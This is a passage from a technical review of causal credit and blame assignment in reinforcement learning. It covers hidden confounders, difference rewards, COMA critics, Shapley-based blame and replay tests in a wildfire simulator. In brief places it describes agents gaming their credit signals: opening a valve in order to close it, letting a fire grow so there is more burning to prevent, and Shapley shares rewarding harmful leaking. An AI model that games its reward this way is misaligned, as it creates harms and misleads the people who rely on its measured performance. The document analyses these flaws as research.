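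Their repair uses the fact that engineers control the agent's computation. They choose a variable z through which the observations influence the action, such as the action the agent intended before random exploration changed it. The model learns to predict z, and then the outcome given both z and the action actually taken. Averaging over z gives the interventional answer:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(z) · P(y | z, a)

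This is called backdoor adjustment. It would also work for the relief valve if the plant recorded what each operator meant to do and occasionally overrode that choice at random. The table gives the harm rates that such records would contain.

| Operator's intention | Valve opened | Valve left shut |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 36.2% | 54.4% |
| Leave shut | 5.8% | 9.6% |
| Average over both intentions | 21% | 32% |

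The averages are correct although nobody measured the pressure. The method depends on the overrides, because without them the 54.4% and 5.8% would be missing. Rezende and colleagues set the probability of exploration to 1% in their tests of planning by tree search. If the plant chose the valve position at random in 1% of moments, 10,000 moments would contain only about 25 overrides of each kind. Keeping the valve shut when an operator intended to open it would also raise the risk of harm by 18 percentage points each time.

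Rezende and colleagues calculated what both kinds of model would learn from 500 random policies in the bear example. The better the policy that produced the data, the more the uncorrected model overestimated the reward the agent could get. The corrected model's estimates were always achievable and never fell below the value of that policy. In a small version of Pac-Man, the agent got visibly less reward when it planned with the uncorrected model than with the corrected one. In a 3D maze that placed food at random on the left or right, the corrected model correctly predicted food in about half of its simulations, while the uncorrected model was too optimistic.

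The corrected model remains accurate when the policy changes, but only for policies that choose actions from the starting state, earlier actions and z. The correction does not cover other changes to the environment. It also requires z, which historical logs rarely include.

### Counterfactual search needs the right model

Buesing and colleagues apply the three steps of counterfactual inference described earlier to recorded episodes. Their algorithm, counterfactually guided policy search, then raises the probability of simulated actions that succeeded. In their box-pushing puzzle, each tile looked empty 90% of the time, so the layout became clear only over many steps. For each recorded episode, the algorithm inferred a layout and simulated ten alternative runs.

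A model that generated layouts from scratch often produced unsolvable puzzles, so its estimates of a policy's performance were badly wrong. The error fell as the algorithm used more of each 50-step episode to infer the layout. Policies trained on inferred layouts also outperformed those trained by two model-based methods that did not use hindsight.

The researchers helped the algorithm in these tests by giving it the true rules for movement, observation and reward, and by letting it see the real layouts while it learned to infer them. They also assumed no further hidden confounders. They warn that if the algorithm infers the circumstances poorly, it could attribute the environment's effects to the agent's actions, and so make the alternatives look too good.

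The relief valve shows how badly credit assignment can fail when a model misses a hidden cause. Suppose we calculate counterfactual credit from the operators' logs, first with a model that omits pressure and then with one that includes it. In both models, I assume monotonicity, which means the valve position with the lower harm rate never causes harm that the other position would have avoided.

| Recorded event | Credit without pressure in the model | Credit with pressure in the model |
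|---|---|---|
| Valve opened, harm followed | −0.73 | 0 |
| Valve left shut, harm followed | 0 | −0.40 |

The calculation is the same in both columns. When the model omits pressure, the calculation assigns all the blame to opening the valve, which never made a difference, and none to leaving it shut.

### Variables that only accompany the cause

Some models include the real cause but also rely on a variable that merely accompanies it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in world models, which predict the next state from the current state and action. A world model trained only on rainy days may predict that a car will slow down when the driver turns on the wipers.

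The analysis covers linear models. Suppose the outcome is β times its real cause, and in the training data a spurious variable is nearly γ times that cause. A model can then give the spurious variable any weight λ, reduce the weight on the real cause from β to β − λγ, and fit the data equally well on average. Standard training methods penalise large weights. If β and γ are both 1, the penalty is smaller when the weight is split between the two variables than when it is all on the real cause.

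When the two variables no longer move together, the expected error of the prediction is at most

X_max · |λ| · (|γ| + 1) + ε

Here X_max is the largest value a variable can take, and ε is the correct model's largest error. Zhu and colleagues show that |λ| is at most 1/2 with one real cause and one spurious variable, and that it grows as the correlation in the training data gets stronger. Each spurious variable adds a term of this kind. In their bound on how far the model misjudges a policy's value, the contribution of spurious variables rises with their share of the model's inputs and with 1/(1 − discount factor)², which is 400 for a discount factor of 0.95 and 10,000 for 0.99.

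These are upper limits, so removing spurious variables improves the guarantee but may not always improve the model. The theory also assumes that the true causal structure is known and that the real causes are among the recorded variables.

In practice, an algorithm has to learn the causal structure. The paper's method, FOCUS, tests whether a current variable still helps predict a variable at the next step once the other current variables are known. It leaves other next-step variables out of the test because they may be colliders. FOCUS identified causal links in a toy driving task with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 65% for a version without this rule.

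Zhu and colleagues then trained driving policies on three sets of recorded data and compared FOCUS with MOPO, an established method that uses an ordinary world model. FOCUS scored 68.1 and MOPO −30.3 on data from random policies. On the most varied data, FOCUS scored 86.2 and MOPO 46.2. Both failed on data from a single fixed policy, where FOCUS scored −58.9 and MOPO −50.1, because the data were too uniform for even the causal model to generalise.

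Structure learning would not correct the error in the plant example. A test on the operators' logs would show that valve position and harm are related, so the learned structure would correctly keep the link between them. But the model would still estimate the size and sign of the effect from the same confounded data, so opening the valve would still look harmful.

Agents that explore for themselves can also learn to depend on a spurious variable. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) built eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, including one where traffic was heavy by day and light at night. It trained agents with SAC, a standard algorithm, and then broke the correlations. The agents' scores fell to between 8% and 81% of their training level. A method that sought out uncertain situations did little better, at 5% to 83%, perhaps because the training environment contained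 few exceptions to the correlations.

Ding and colleagues created the exceptions artificially. Their method takes a recorded state, replaces one feature with a very different value from an otherwise similar state, and uses a learned causal model to predict what would follow. Agents trained on a mixture of real and altered data scored 61% to 104%. The replacements sometimes break real causal links too, and performance collapsed when more than 80% of the data were altered.

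### Adjusting for what the records contain

If the plant had recorded the pressure, correcting the estimate would only require calculating the harm rate at each pressure and averaging the rates, weighted by how common each pressure is. For an open valve, this gives the correct figure, 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.21. The method assumes that the records include everything that affects both the action and the outcome, and that each action sometimes occurs in each situation.

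Adjusting for an imperfect measurement of the hidden cause may not be enough to rank the actions correctly. If a gauge shows the correct pressure level 95% of the time, adjusting for its reading gives harm rates of 27.0% for opening the valve and 23.2% for shutting it, so opening still looks worse. The gauge's errors matter because operators respond to the real pressure. When the gauge reads low and the valve is open, the pressure is high in about a third of cases. The adjusted rates rank the two actions correctly only when the gauge's accuracy reaches about 97%.

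*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports more favorable results for such stand-ins, or proxies. In its three simulated decision problems, policies that used a noisy proxy for the hidden cause earned about 65% more than policies without one. But a proxy also helps a policy choose better actions for each case, so the gain does not show how much bias the method removed.

Several proxies can in principle do more than a single proxy. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use a patient's past and present condition as two proxies for an unrecorded risk level. They tested the method in a simulated clinic with four health states and three intensities of treatment over nine hours. An uncorrected model predicted the next hour well, but its errors grew quickly when it simulated several hours. The corrected model was more accurate from the second hour on, although its policy's reward was only about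 1.4% higher.

The paper's proof requires the hidden cause to persist over time, because past observations contain no information about a cause that changes independently at every step. It also requires certain probability matrices to be invertible. In the paper's clinic test, one of these matrices has eight rows, for four health states at two risk levels, but only four columns. Only square matrices have inverses, so the proof does not cover this test. The method corrects the predicted rewards but still averages the changes in health over the doctors' confounded choices.

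*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that most reinforcement learning research ignores hidden confounders, and describes another fix, instrumental variables. An instrument is a recorded factor that changes the action, is unrelated to the hidden cause, and affects the outcome only through the action. Suppose a reminder appears at random and makes operators 10 percentage points more likely to open the valve at either pressure. Harm then falls from 22.9% to 21.8%. Dividing this 1.1-point fall by the 10-point rise in openings gives an effect of −0.11 per opening, which equals the difference between 21% and 32%. If the reminder also made operators more careful in other ways, the estimate would be wrong.

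### Bounds can protect the wrong action

When no such information is available, a method can calculate the worst outcome that fits the data. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) does this for action-values. Its method uses the recorded results for the share of cases in which the recorded policy took the action, and assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst possible next state for the rest. This lower bound is valid for any hidden confounder, as long as the limits on the reward are correct.

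The tests used twelve Atari games in which the learner watched an expert program play but could not see part of the screen. In Pong, for example, the expert aimed for the centre only when the opponent was in a corner, so a learner that could not see the opponent would overestimate centre shots. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the new method averaged 1.04. DQN, a standard algorithm that learns action-values, averaged 0.10 from the same demonstrations. A DQN agent that explored for itself averaged 0.13 after a million steps and usually began to improve only after about three million.

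These results probably overstate how well the bounds handle confounding. The other methods in the main comparison were all versions of DQN, which can overrate actions missing from its data even when no cause is hidden. The lower bound penalises actions that the recorded policy rarely took, so it favours an expert's usual choices, which helps when the expert plays well.

For the relief valve, the bounds put the harm rate between 18.1% and 68.1% for opening, and between 4.8% and 54.8% for shutting. Each range contains the true rate, but an agent that chooses the action with the better worst case will leave the valve shut. The true harm rate for shutting is 32%, which is below the guaranteed maximum of 54.8% but still higher than the rate for opening.

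### Experiments on the disputed action

Randomising the valve position answers the question without measuring pressure. To reach the earlier standard of a two-standard-error gap, the plant would need about 130 moments with each position. Those 260 moments would involve about nine more harms than if the operators had kept control. The result is reliable only if the valve is set to each chosen position and the plant records every outcome. It gives only the average effect unless the plant records something that distinguishes one moment from another.

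A simulator lets researchers test a trained policy without causing harm. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes a medical system that has learned to associate arm pain with heart attacks and therefore recommends emergency care for a minor arm injury. The method changes one feature at a time, for instance by removing the arm pain from a heart-attack patient, and checks how well the policy then performs. A poor result may just mean that the change made the task harder, so the method also runs policies trained on other sets of features and flags a possible spurious correlation only if one of them does much better.

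Gajcin and Dusparic save effort by testing only states where the policy's expected return is at a local peak, usually because a large reward is near. Finding misplaced blame would also require testing the states just before an accident, where expected return is low.

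## Who is blamed when several agents act together?

In a team, the other agents can affect an outcome much as a hidden cause would, but engineers can usually record what every agent did during training. A method can then estimate what would have happened if one agent had acted differently while the others acted as they did. This works well when one agent's action decided the outcome. When several agents contributed to a harm, the method can assign no blame to any of them, or full blame to each.

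The methods below are for cooperative teams, whose members all receive the same reward. If one agent in a team of ten causes an accident, the other nine receive the same penalty unless something separates their contributions.

### The team's reward without one agent's action

The difference reward is the team's reward minus the reward it would have had without one agent's action:

Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

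Here a stands for the actions of all agents, a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except agent i, and cᵢ for a reference action such as doing nothing. A bystander gets a difference reward of zero, because the outcome would have been the same without it. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) notes that difference rewards remove much of the noise that other agents' actions create.

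The subtracted term does not depend on agent i's action. For a single decision, it therefore works like the baselines described earlier, and any action that raises the difference reward raises the team's reward by the same amount.

Difference rewards can fail over several steps, because an agent's earlier actions can change the terms subtracted later. Suppose an agent opens a valve and closes it one step later, just before the open valve would cause a harm of 1. Opening the valve has no immediate effect, so its difference reward is 0. Closing it earns +1, because doing nothing would have led to the harm. The total is +1, compared with 0 for never touching the valve, although the team's return is 0 either way. An agent that maximises the sum of these rewards would learn to create dangers and then avert them. Comparing whole returns after each action, rather than immediate rewards, avoids this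 problem.

Difference rewards also need information that may not be available. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) points out that calculating them requires either the complete reward function or a resettable simulator, and that choosing the reference action can be difficult. Moghaddasi uses such a simulator, and a later section compares the replayed results with learned critics' estimates.

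### COMA's baseline

Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, uses a critic in place of extra simulations. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, train a single critic that receives the state of the environment and every agent's action. The credit for agent i is

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σₐ′ πᵢ(a′ | oᵢ) · Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′))

where oᵢ is what agent i has observed. The sum is the return that the critic predicts if agent i draws a new action from its own policy while the others' actions stay the same. Nobody has to pick a reference action, because the agent's usual behaviour takes its place.

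The sum depends on the other agents' actions but not on the action that agent i took. If the agents choose independently, given what each has observed, subtracting the sum as a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The calculation also takes little computation. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, but the critic only needs to output ten values for each agent.

In simulated StarCraft battles, where each agent had a narrow field of view, COMA did significantly better on average than other actor-critic methods for teams. Its best agents were competitive with central controllers that received the full state. The tests measured success in battle and did not measure harm.

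Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the original critic receives the true state, whereas each agent must act on its own limited history of observations. This mismatch can bias the critic's values when the agents see only part of the environment. Amato adds that newer methods usually outperform COMA, which is no longer widely used. One of them, MAPPO, gives every agent the same advantage, so it does not separate one agent's blame from another's.

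A penalty can also arrive after the responsible agent has gone. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021) studies teams whose members can drop out during an episode, for instance when a robot's battery runs out. An agent that has left does not receive the rewards its team earns later, so it cannot learn from them without some correction. The paper's version of COMA has a critic that accepts a changing number of agents and passes later value back to those that have left. It significantly outperformed the comparison methods on tasks where agents appear or disappear. The experiments measured shared reward, but a robot that starts a fire and is destroyed before the fire spreads could miss the later penalty in the same way.

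### Two leaks and one harm

Suppose two agents each look after a tank of waste beside a river. At every step, each agent either seals its tank or lets it leak. The team's reward is −1 if the fish in the river die and 0 otherwise. The reference action is sealing the tank. At one step, both tanks leaked and the fish died.

| | One leak is enough to kill the fish | Only two leaks together kill the fish |
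|---|---|---|
| Team's reward with both leaks | −1 | −1 |
| Team's reward if one agent had sealed its tank | −1 | 0 |
| Difference reward of each agent | 0 | −1 |
| Sum of the difference rewards | 0 | −2 |
| Shapley value of each agent | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If one leak is enough to kill the fish, neither agent gets any blame, because the other leak would have killed them anyway. This is the same overdetermination problem as in the forest fire example. If it takes both leaks, each agent gets the full blame, and the total is twice the harm. With ten agents, the total would be zero if one leak is enough and ten times the harm if all ten are needed.

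The Shapley value, applied to one agent's successive actions in the section on hindsight methods, can also divide an outcome among agents. Here it averages the harm each leak adds over the two orders in which the leaks could be added. The first leak adds all the harm if one is enough, and the second adds all of it if both are needed. Each agent comes first in one order and second in the other, so each gets a blame of 0.5 in both cases.

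*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a three-agent example of the same surplus, in which difference rewards of 6, 6 and 3 add up to one more than the team's total. It warns that the surplus matters when agents learn directly from these credits. Whether it does depends on how they learn. If each agent updates its own policy, a blame of 1 for each leak is correct, since either agent could have prevented the whole harm. The double counting becomes an error when someone adds up the blame or uses it to divide compensation.

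### How a harmful habit can persist

Zero blame is a more serious problem for learning. Suppose one leak is enough to cause the harm, and two agents leak with probabilities p and q. Sealing the first agent's tank helps only if the second agent has sealed its own, which happens with probability 1 − q. With a correct critic, COMA therefore gives the first agent, on average, exactly 1 − q less credit for leaking than for sealing. The table assumes that both agents leak equally often, and its last column gives the expected gradient for one agent's log-odds of leaking.

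| Each agent's chance of leaking | Chance of harm | Credit for leaking minus credit for sealing | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | −0.9 | −0.081 |
| 50% | 75% | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| 90% | 99% | −0.1 | −0.009 |
| 99% | 99.99% | −0.01 | −0.0001 |

The signal against leaking is weakest when harm is almost certain. At a 99% chance of leaking, an agent with the only tank on the river would have a gradient of −0.0099, a hundred times stronger than the gradient for each of two agents. With small steps along the exact gradient, two agents take about 70 times as long to reduce their chance of leaking from 99% to 90% as from 90% to 50%.

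The team may never stop leaking if leaking has even a small benefit. Suppose each leak saves the team 0.05 in disposal costs. If the other agent leaks with probability q, leaking is worth 0.05 − (1 − q) more than sealing. This is positive when q is above 95%, so two agents that both start above 95% will learn to leak more. They end up with a return of −0.9, whereas sealing both tanks would give 0. This policy is locally optimal because neither agent can improve the return alone, and Foerster and colleagues prove only that COMA converges to a locally optimal policy, under standard assumptions.

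This trap would exist without COMA, because an ordinary policy gradient with the shared reward has the same expected gradient, only with more noise. Training both agents with one shared network does not remove it, because that network's gradient is the sum of the two agents' gradients, and both point towards leaking.

### When zero is the right signal

COMA's credit of zero is correct for an agent whose teammates will not change their behaviour, such as a new robot joining older machines. If the other agent is certain to leak, sealing one tank saves no fish and lowers the team's reward by 0.05, so the agent should not seal its tank.

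Assigning credit to each agent separately fails when engineers can retrain the whole team, because they need to know whether a joint change would help, and neither agent's credit contains that information. It also fails when someone uses the credit to decide which agent is safe. An inspector who replaced only agents with negative difference rewards would leave both leaking agents in place.

Another exception arises when the other agents respond to the action. Suppose the second agent watches the first and copies it. If the first agent leaks, both tanks leak and the fish die. If it seals its tank, both stay sealed. The first agent's choice decides the outcome, but a method that holds the second agent's leak fixed will find that the first leak made no difference. The second agent's leak is a consequence of the first agent's action, so it does not belong in the baseline.

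### Imagined teammates

*D++* (Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues, 2016) addresses the case in which an agent does something useful but too few others join in. Later researchers have also used its test task. As *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (2020) describes it, rovers explore a plane and earn a reward only if a minimum number of them are close to the same point of interest at the same time. If the minimum is three, a rover that arrives alone gets a difference reward of zero and so has no reason to return.

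D++ adds n imagined copies of the agent and divides the improvement by n:

D++ᵢ(n) = [R(with n extra copies of agent i) − R(as it happened)] / n

For the lone rover, two copies are enough to earn the reward. If the reward is 1, the rover gets a credit of 0.5 for being in a useful place before its teammates have learned to follow.

Adding imagined copies of an agent could also help with harms that several agents have to prevent together, such as a flood that takes three robots to hold back. It would not help at the river unless the copy replaced the other agent, because adding another sealed tank does not stop the existing leak. Copies can also create blame for harms that never happened. If the fish die only when two tanks leak, and just one is leaking, an imagined copy of the agent responsible adds the second leak, and the formula gives a credit of −1 even though no fish died.

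D++ also requires several extra evaluations for each real agent and a reward function or simulator that accepts hypothetical agents. It assumes that a copy of one agent can do a teammate's job, which is unrealistic when a task needs different skills.

### What equal shares cost

Assigning credit by Shapley values would stop the agents from leaking into the river. If one leak is enough to cause the harm and each agent saves 0.05 by leaking, the team's return when both leak is −0.9, and each agent's share is −0.45. An agent that seals its tank gets a share of 0, so each has a strong reason to stop leaking even if the other always leaks.

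Shapley shares can also encourage harm that the team's reward would discourage. Suppose the fish die only if both tanks leak, and each leak saves 0.6. One leak alone gives the team a return of 0.6, while two give 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. With both tanks leaking, each agent's difference reward is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, which correctly discourages leaking. The Shapley value splits the 0.2 evenly, so each agent gets +0.1 for leaking, but would get 0 if it sealed its tank. Agents that maximise their Shapley shares will therefore both keep leaking and kill the fish, even though either could raise the team's return by stopping.

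Exact shares of blame also take a lot of computation, because they require an outcome for every possible group of agents: 1,024 groups for ten agents and over a million for twenty. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that practical methods estimate them from a random sample of groups, which adds noise.

Developers now apply both approaches to teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares a team's results with and without one agent, a procedure discussed in the next section. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains agents on Shapley-based credit plus rewards for the team's accuracy and for correct use of tools.

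### Properties that no method can combine

Shapley values are fair in some respects and give bad incentives in others. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that any method faces a conflict of this kind. They divide blame for a team's shortfall, defined as the expected return of the best joint policy minus the return of the actual one. Their outcome is therefore average performance, not a particular accident. They show that no method can have all four of these properties:

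- Efficiency: the agents' blame adds up to the whole shortfall.
- Symmetry: agents that contribute equally to the shortfall get equal blame.
- Invariance: an agent gets no blame if improving its policy would never help, whichever other agents also improved.
- Performance monotonicity: an agent never gets more blame for switching to a policy that is at least as good for the team, given what the others do.

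The Shapley value has the first three properties but not the last, which can penalise caution. Suppose, for example, that agent A can fill a tank or drain it, and agent B can close a valve or leave it open. Filling the tank causes a harm of 1 if the valve is open and none if it is closed. Draining it causes a harm of 0.6 either way. B always leaves the valve open.

If A fills the tank, the shortfall is 1. A alone could reduce it by 0.4 and B alone could eliminate it, so A's Shapley blame is 0.2. If A drains the tank instead, the shortfall is 0.6, but neither agent can reduce it alone, so they share the blame equally and A gets 0.3. Draining the tank therefore reduces the harm by 40% but increases A's blame by 50%.

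Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same fault in a simulation. Two agents steered one figure across a grid with dangerous cells, and the second could override the first by taking a penalty. The second agent planned its overrides with a model of the first. Its policy was best when that model was accurate, so an accurate model should also have brought it the least blame. This held when blame was measured by marginal contribution, which is how much the agent could have improved the outcome alone. Under the Shapley value, the agent could get less blame by planning with an inaccurate model.

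Another experiment tested how blame depends on the need for coordination. Four agents moved through a graph and received +1 at each step if at least m of them took the lower route, and −1 otherwise. All four always took the upper route. The table gives the total blame, which I calculated from the definitions, as a multiple of the team's shortfall.

| Agents needed on the lower route | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
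|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

Marginal contribution behaves like the difference reward in the river example. It blames every agent in full when any one of them could have fixed the problem, and blames nobody when fixing it would have taken two or more agents. The Banzhaf index weights every group of agents equally, rather than every group size as the Shapley value does, and the total blame it assigns can also exceed the shortfall.

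The researchers propose average participation as a compromise. It takes the improvement that each group could have made, divides it equally among the members who contribute to it, and averages over all groups. It never assigns more total blame than the shortfall, and it satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity. But when three or four agents would have had to change together, it leaves most of the shortfall unassigned.

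Blame also becomes less reliable when the agents' policies are uncertain. In the experiments, Shapley blame based on a single estimate of those policies typically assigned an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. A cautious version assigned each agent no more than the smallest amount consistent with the possible policies. It never assigned an agent too much, but it left more of the shortfall unassigned as uncertainty increased.

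### Blame for one particular failure

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) start from the Halpern-Pearl definition of actual causality to identify the causes of a particular failure. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, they argue that this definition goes wrong when agents respond to one another.

In one example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine. An assassin sees which drink is protected and poisons the other. The bodyguard protects the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, we can hold fixed the fact that the wine is poisoned. An antidote in the wine would then have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But if the bodyguard had protected the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the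 water and the victim would still have died.

In another example, an assassin poisons the water at the first opportunity and would otherwise have done so at the second. Preventing the death requires changing both decisions. Under the but-for test, the death therefore has a strange joint cause, made up of poisoning the water the first time and not poisoning it the second time.

The paper's new definition handles both cases by taking into account what each agent knew. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined alternative. Other changes that the alternative requires count as background conditions. The definition also rules out any cause for which a smaller set of changes would have been enough. Under this definition, the assassin alone is responsible in each case.

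The second story also shows a perverse incentive in an established measure of responsibility, which divides an agent's part in a cause by the number of actions that would have had to change. An assassin's responsibility drops from 1 to 1/2 if he would have tried again. The new method gives 1 in both cases. COMA has a similar weakness. If an agent's policy is certain to cause the harm at the next step anyway, the critic's estimate is the same whether or not the agent leaks now.

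The researchers tested the definitions on a card game between two teams of two, using 50 games that the agents had failed to win for each of five deck sizes. When the two agents made 12 decisions in total, the Halpern-Pearl definition included at least two ineligible actions among its causes in half of the games, and the but-for test included at least three. Correcting such errors changed the agents' combined responsibility, and the largest change was between 50% and 112%, depending on the method. These figures measure disagreement with the new definition, not with an independent record of who was to blame. The calculations assumed that the agents' policies and the luck in each game were fully known, and searched through every combination of up to four changes.

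### Effects that pass through other agents

Blame can also depend on how another agent would have reacted. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) considers an AI system that recommends sepsis treatments to a clinician, who can override them. Suppose treatment fails, and a different recommendation would have saved the patient. This could be because the other treatment would have worked, or because the clinician would have overridden it with one that did.

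The method separates these possibilities in two steps. It first simulates the alternative recommendation and records how the clinician would have responded from then on. It then reruns the original episode with the AI system's actual recommendations but the clinician's simulated responses. Any change in the outcome is the part of the effect that passes through the clinician.

One study of failed treatments examined alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even with a fairly trusting simulated clinician, close to 40% of the AI system's alternatives had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician alone. Penalising the original recommendation in such a case would largely mean penalising it for not prompting a different response from the clinician.

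These figures assume that luck works like the ordered segments described earlier. In a test with a known causal model, using the wrong order could make the estimates much less accurate. The sepsis results changed little under five other randomly chosen sets of orders, but the simulator provided no true answer to check them against.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to divide the whole effect of an action. In its example, a clinician accepts a recommendation for mechanical ventilation, and the treatment later fails. Giving a drug that raises blood pressure instead would have had an 82% chance of success. The method attributes 54.4% of this effect to changes in the patient's condition and 45.6% to what the clinician and the AI system would have done afterwards. It divides the second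 part with Shapley values because the separate effects through each agent do not add up to their joint effect. In the paper's tests, the discrepancy was as large as 95%.

The researchers suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI system's later recommendations should bear only 73.5% of the blame. This reduction depends on what the clinician could have foreseen, which the causal calculation does not measure. The reduction also does not make the AI system responsible for the other 26.5%, because that share comes from better recommendations the system would have made if the clinician had chosen differently.

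## How accurate is the blame when it is checked by replay?

Replay in a simulator can reveal many of the errors described so far. Researchers restore a saved state, change one action and let the episode continue. They can then compare the change in the outcome with the credit a learned method gave to the original action.

### Restoring the luck as well as the moment

A good replay also restores the random numbers, which simulation researchers call using common random numbers. Suppose a simulated machine follows the equation used earlier, so a fast start causes harm if U is below 0.3 and a slow start causes harm if U is below 0.1. The fast start's credit is its return minus the return of one replay with a slow start. The table compares replays that keep U with replays that draw a new value.

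| Credit for the fast start | Same luck | New luck |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (blame) | 20% of replays | 27% |
| 0 | 80% | 66% |
| +1 (praise) | 0% | 7% |
| Average credit | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Keeping the luck the same in the replay nearly halves the variance, and the dangerous start never gets praise. The dangerous start also gets blame less often than in the last column, where some of the blame is for harms that a slow start would not have avoided on the same morning.

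The simulator's code determines what counts as the same luck. If the simulator used separate random numbers for fast and slow starts, reusing them would give the results in the last column. So replay cannot show which of the earlier assumptions about luck is right for a real machine.

### A wildfire that can burn twice

Moghaddasi built the wildfire simulator FLARE (Fireline Learning Agents in a Replayable Environment) to test credit this way. A fire starts at a random place on a 64-by-64 grid and spreads partly by chance for up to 100 steps. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight it. At each step, each of these eight agents chooses one of 20 actions, which pair one of five moves with one of four suppression options, such as clearing a strip to bare soil, wetting a cell or doing nothing. An aircraft may not drop water next to a ground crew, so the agents can get in each other's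 way. Each agent sees only the nearby part of the map, a rough summary of the whole fire and a few facts about itself.

The experiment compared four training signals. One was a difference reward from replay, which Moghaddasi calls simulator credit. For each agent, the simulator repeats one step without that agent's treatment, using the same random draw for fire spread. The agent's reward is the amount of burning its treatment prevented in that step. An agent earns nothing for treating the same cells as a teammate, as in other cases of overdetermination.

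Eight teams trained on each signal, and all of them then fought the same 30 new fires. The burn score is the time each cell spent burning, up to a cap, averaged over the map. The table gives the average burn score of the middle four teams for each signal.

| Training signal | What each agent receives | Burn score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | The team's reward | 26.6% |
| Local reward | The number of cells it treated on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
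| Simulator credit | The burning its treatment prevented in that step | 20.9% |
| Learned credit | The advantage computed by a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

Simulator credit beat each of the other signals in all eight pairs of teams that shared a random seed. It still beat the shared and local rewards when ground crews had to carry water and cleared strips could also start from burned ground. Its burn score was then 11.3%, compared with 21.2% for the shared reward and 17.5% for the local one.

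The critic gave each agent its own credit, but this did not help. Four of its eight policies had also stopped changing, because every action's score had passed a limit built into the network. Removing the limit let most of the policies keep learning, but all eight teams still burned more than teams with the shared reward. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini et al.) had already shown that exact difference rewards outperform COMA, and Moghaddasi confirmed this using the same learning algorithm for both methods.

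Simulator credit also has weaknesses. It covers a single step, so an agent that clears a strip gets no credit when the strip stops the fire ten steps later. On the one fire that Moghaddasi chose in advance to examine closely, ground crews trained with this signal tended to wet burning cells directly. Agents could also gain credit by letting a fire grow so that they have more burning to prevent, like the agent described earlier that opened a valve in order to close it. The lower burn scores suggest that this was not a serious problem here.

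Shared luck helped far more in FLARE than in the machine example. In a test on 32 saved moments, drawing the spread of the fire separately for the two runs made the variance of simulator credit 934 times larger. No treatment in FLARE can increase burning, so simulator credit should never be negative. With separate draws, 46.9% of the samples were negative, wrongly blaming an agent for a treatment that could not have done harm.

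### Critics that predict returns and misjudge actions

Moghaddasi also used replay in FLARE to grade the critics. He took four trained critics whose policies could still change and chose eight moments for each. From each moment, the simulator replayed each agent's 20 possible actions to the end of the episode, 16 times each, using the same random numbers for all 20 actions. He then put the average returns into COMA's formula in place of the critic's predictions to get the measured credit of each action.

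The critics predicted returns well, with an R² (the share of the variation in returns that the predictions explain) between 0.91 and 0.95. But their credit was typically 9 to 16 times as large as the credit measured by replay. With 64 replays of each action at earlier moments in the fire, the ratio was higher, at 20 to 42, because more replays remove some of the noise that inflates the measured credit. In every case, the critic's credit had a larger error than giving every action zero credit.

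A critic can have a high R² and still make such errors, as the earlier machine example showed. In FLARE's tests with 16 replays, the critics' typical error in predicting the return was about 80 to 160 times as large as the typical measured credit.

Credit that is too large does not necessarily damage training, because the algorithm rescales credit within each batch, so multiplying all of it by ten would change nothing. A more serious problem is that the critics give credit to actions that do not matter. In 19 to 47 of each critic's 64 cases (eight agents at eight moments), all 20 actions led to the same return in every replay, but the critic gave them different credit. COMA-style credit averages to zero over an agent's policy, so the critic must have blamed some of those actions. Most of these cases came late in the fire. At earlier moments, with 64 replays, there were at most six.

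The critics also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, although their inputs included each agent's identity and type. The median rank correlation between agents was 0.98 to 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings. Rankings from untrained critics of the same design were just as similar across agents, so the critics had not learned to distinguish between types of agent.

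### Actions that nobody took

A critic learns from the returns of the actions that agents took. Moghaddasi proves that a perfect fit to those returns can leave the credit undetermined. If the critic's prediction for an untaken action rises by λ, its fit stays the same, because the data contain no return for that action. But the credit for the action taken falls by pλ, where p is the policy's probability of choosing the untaken action.

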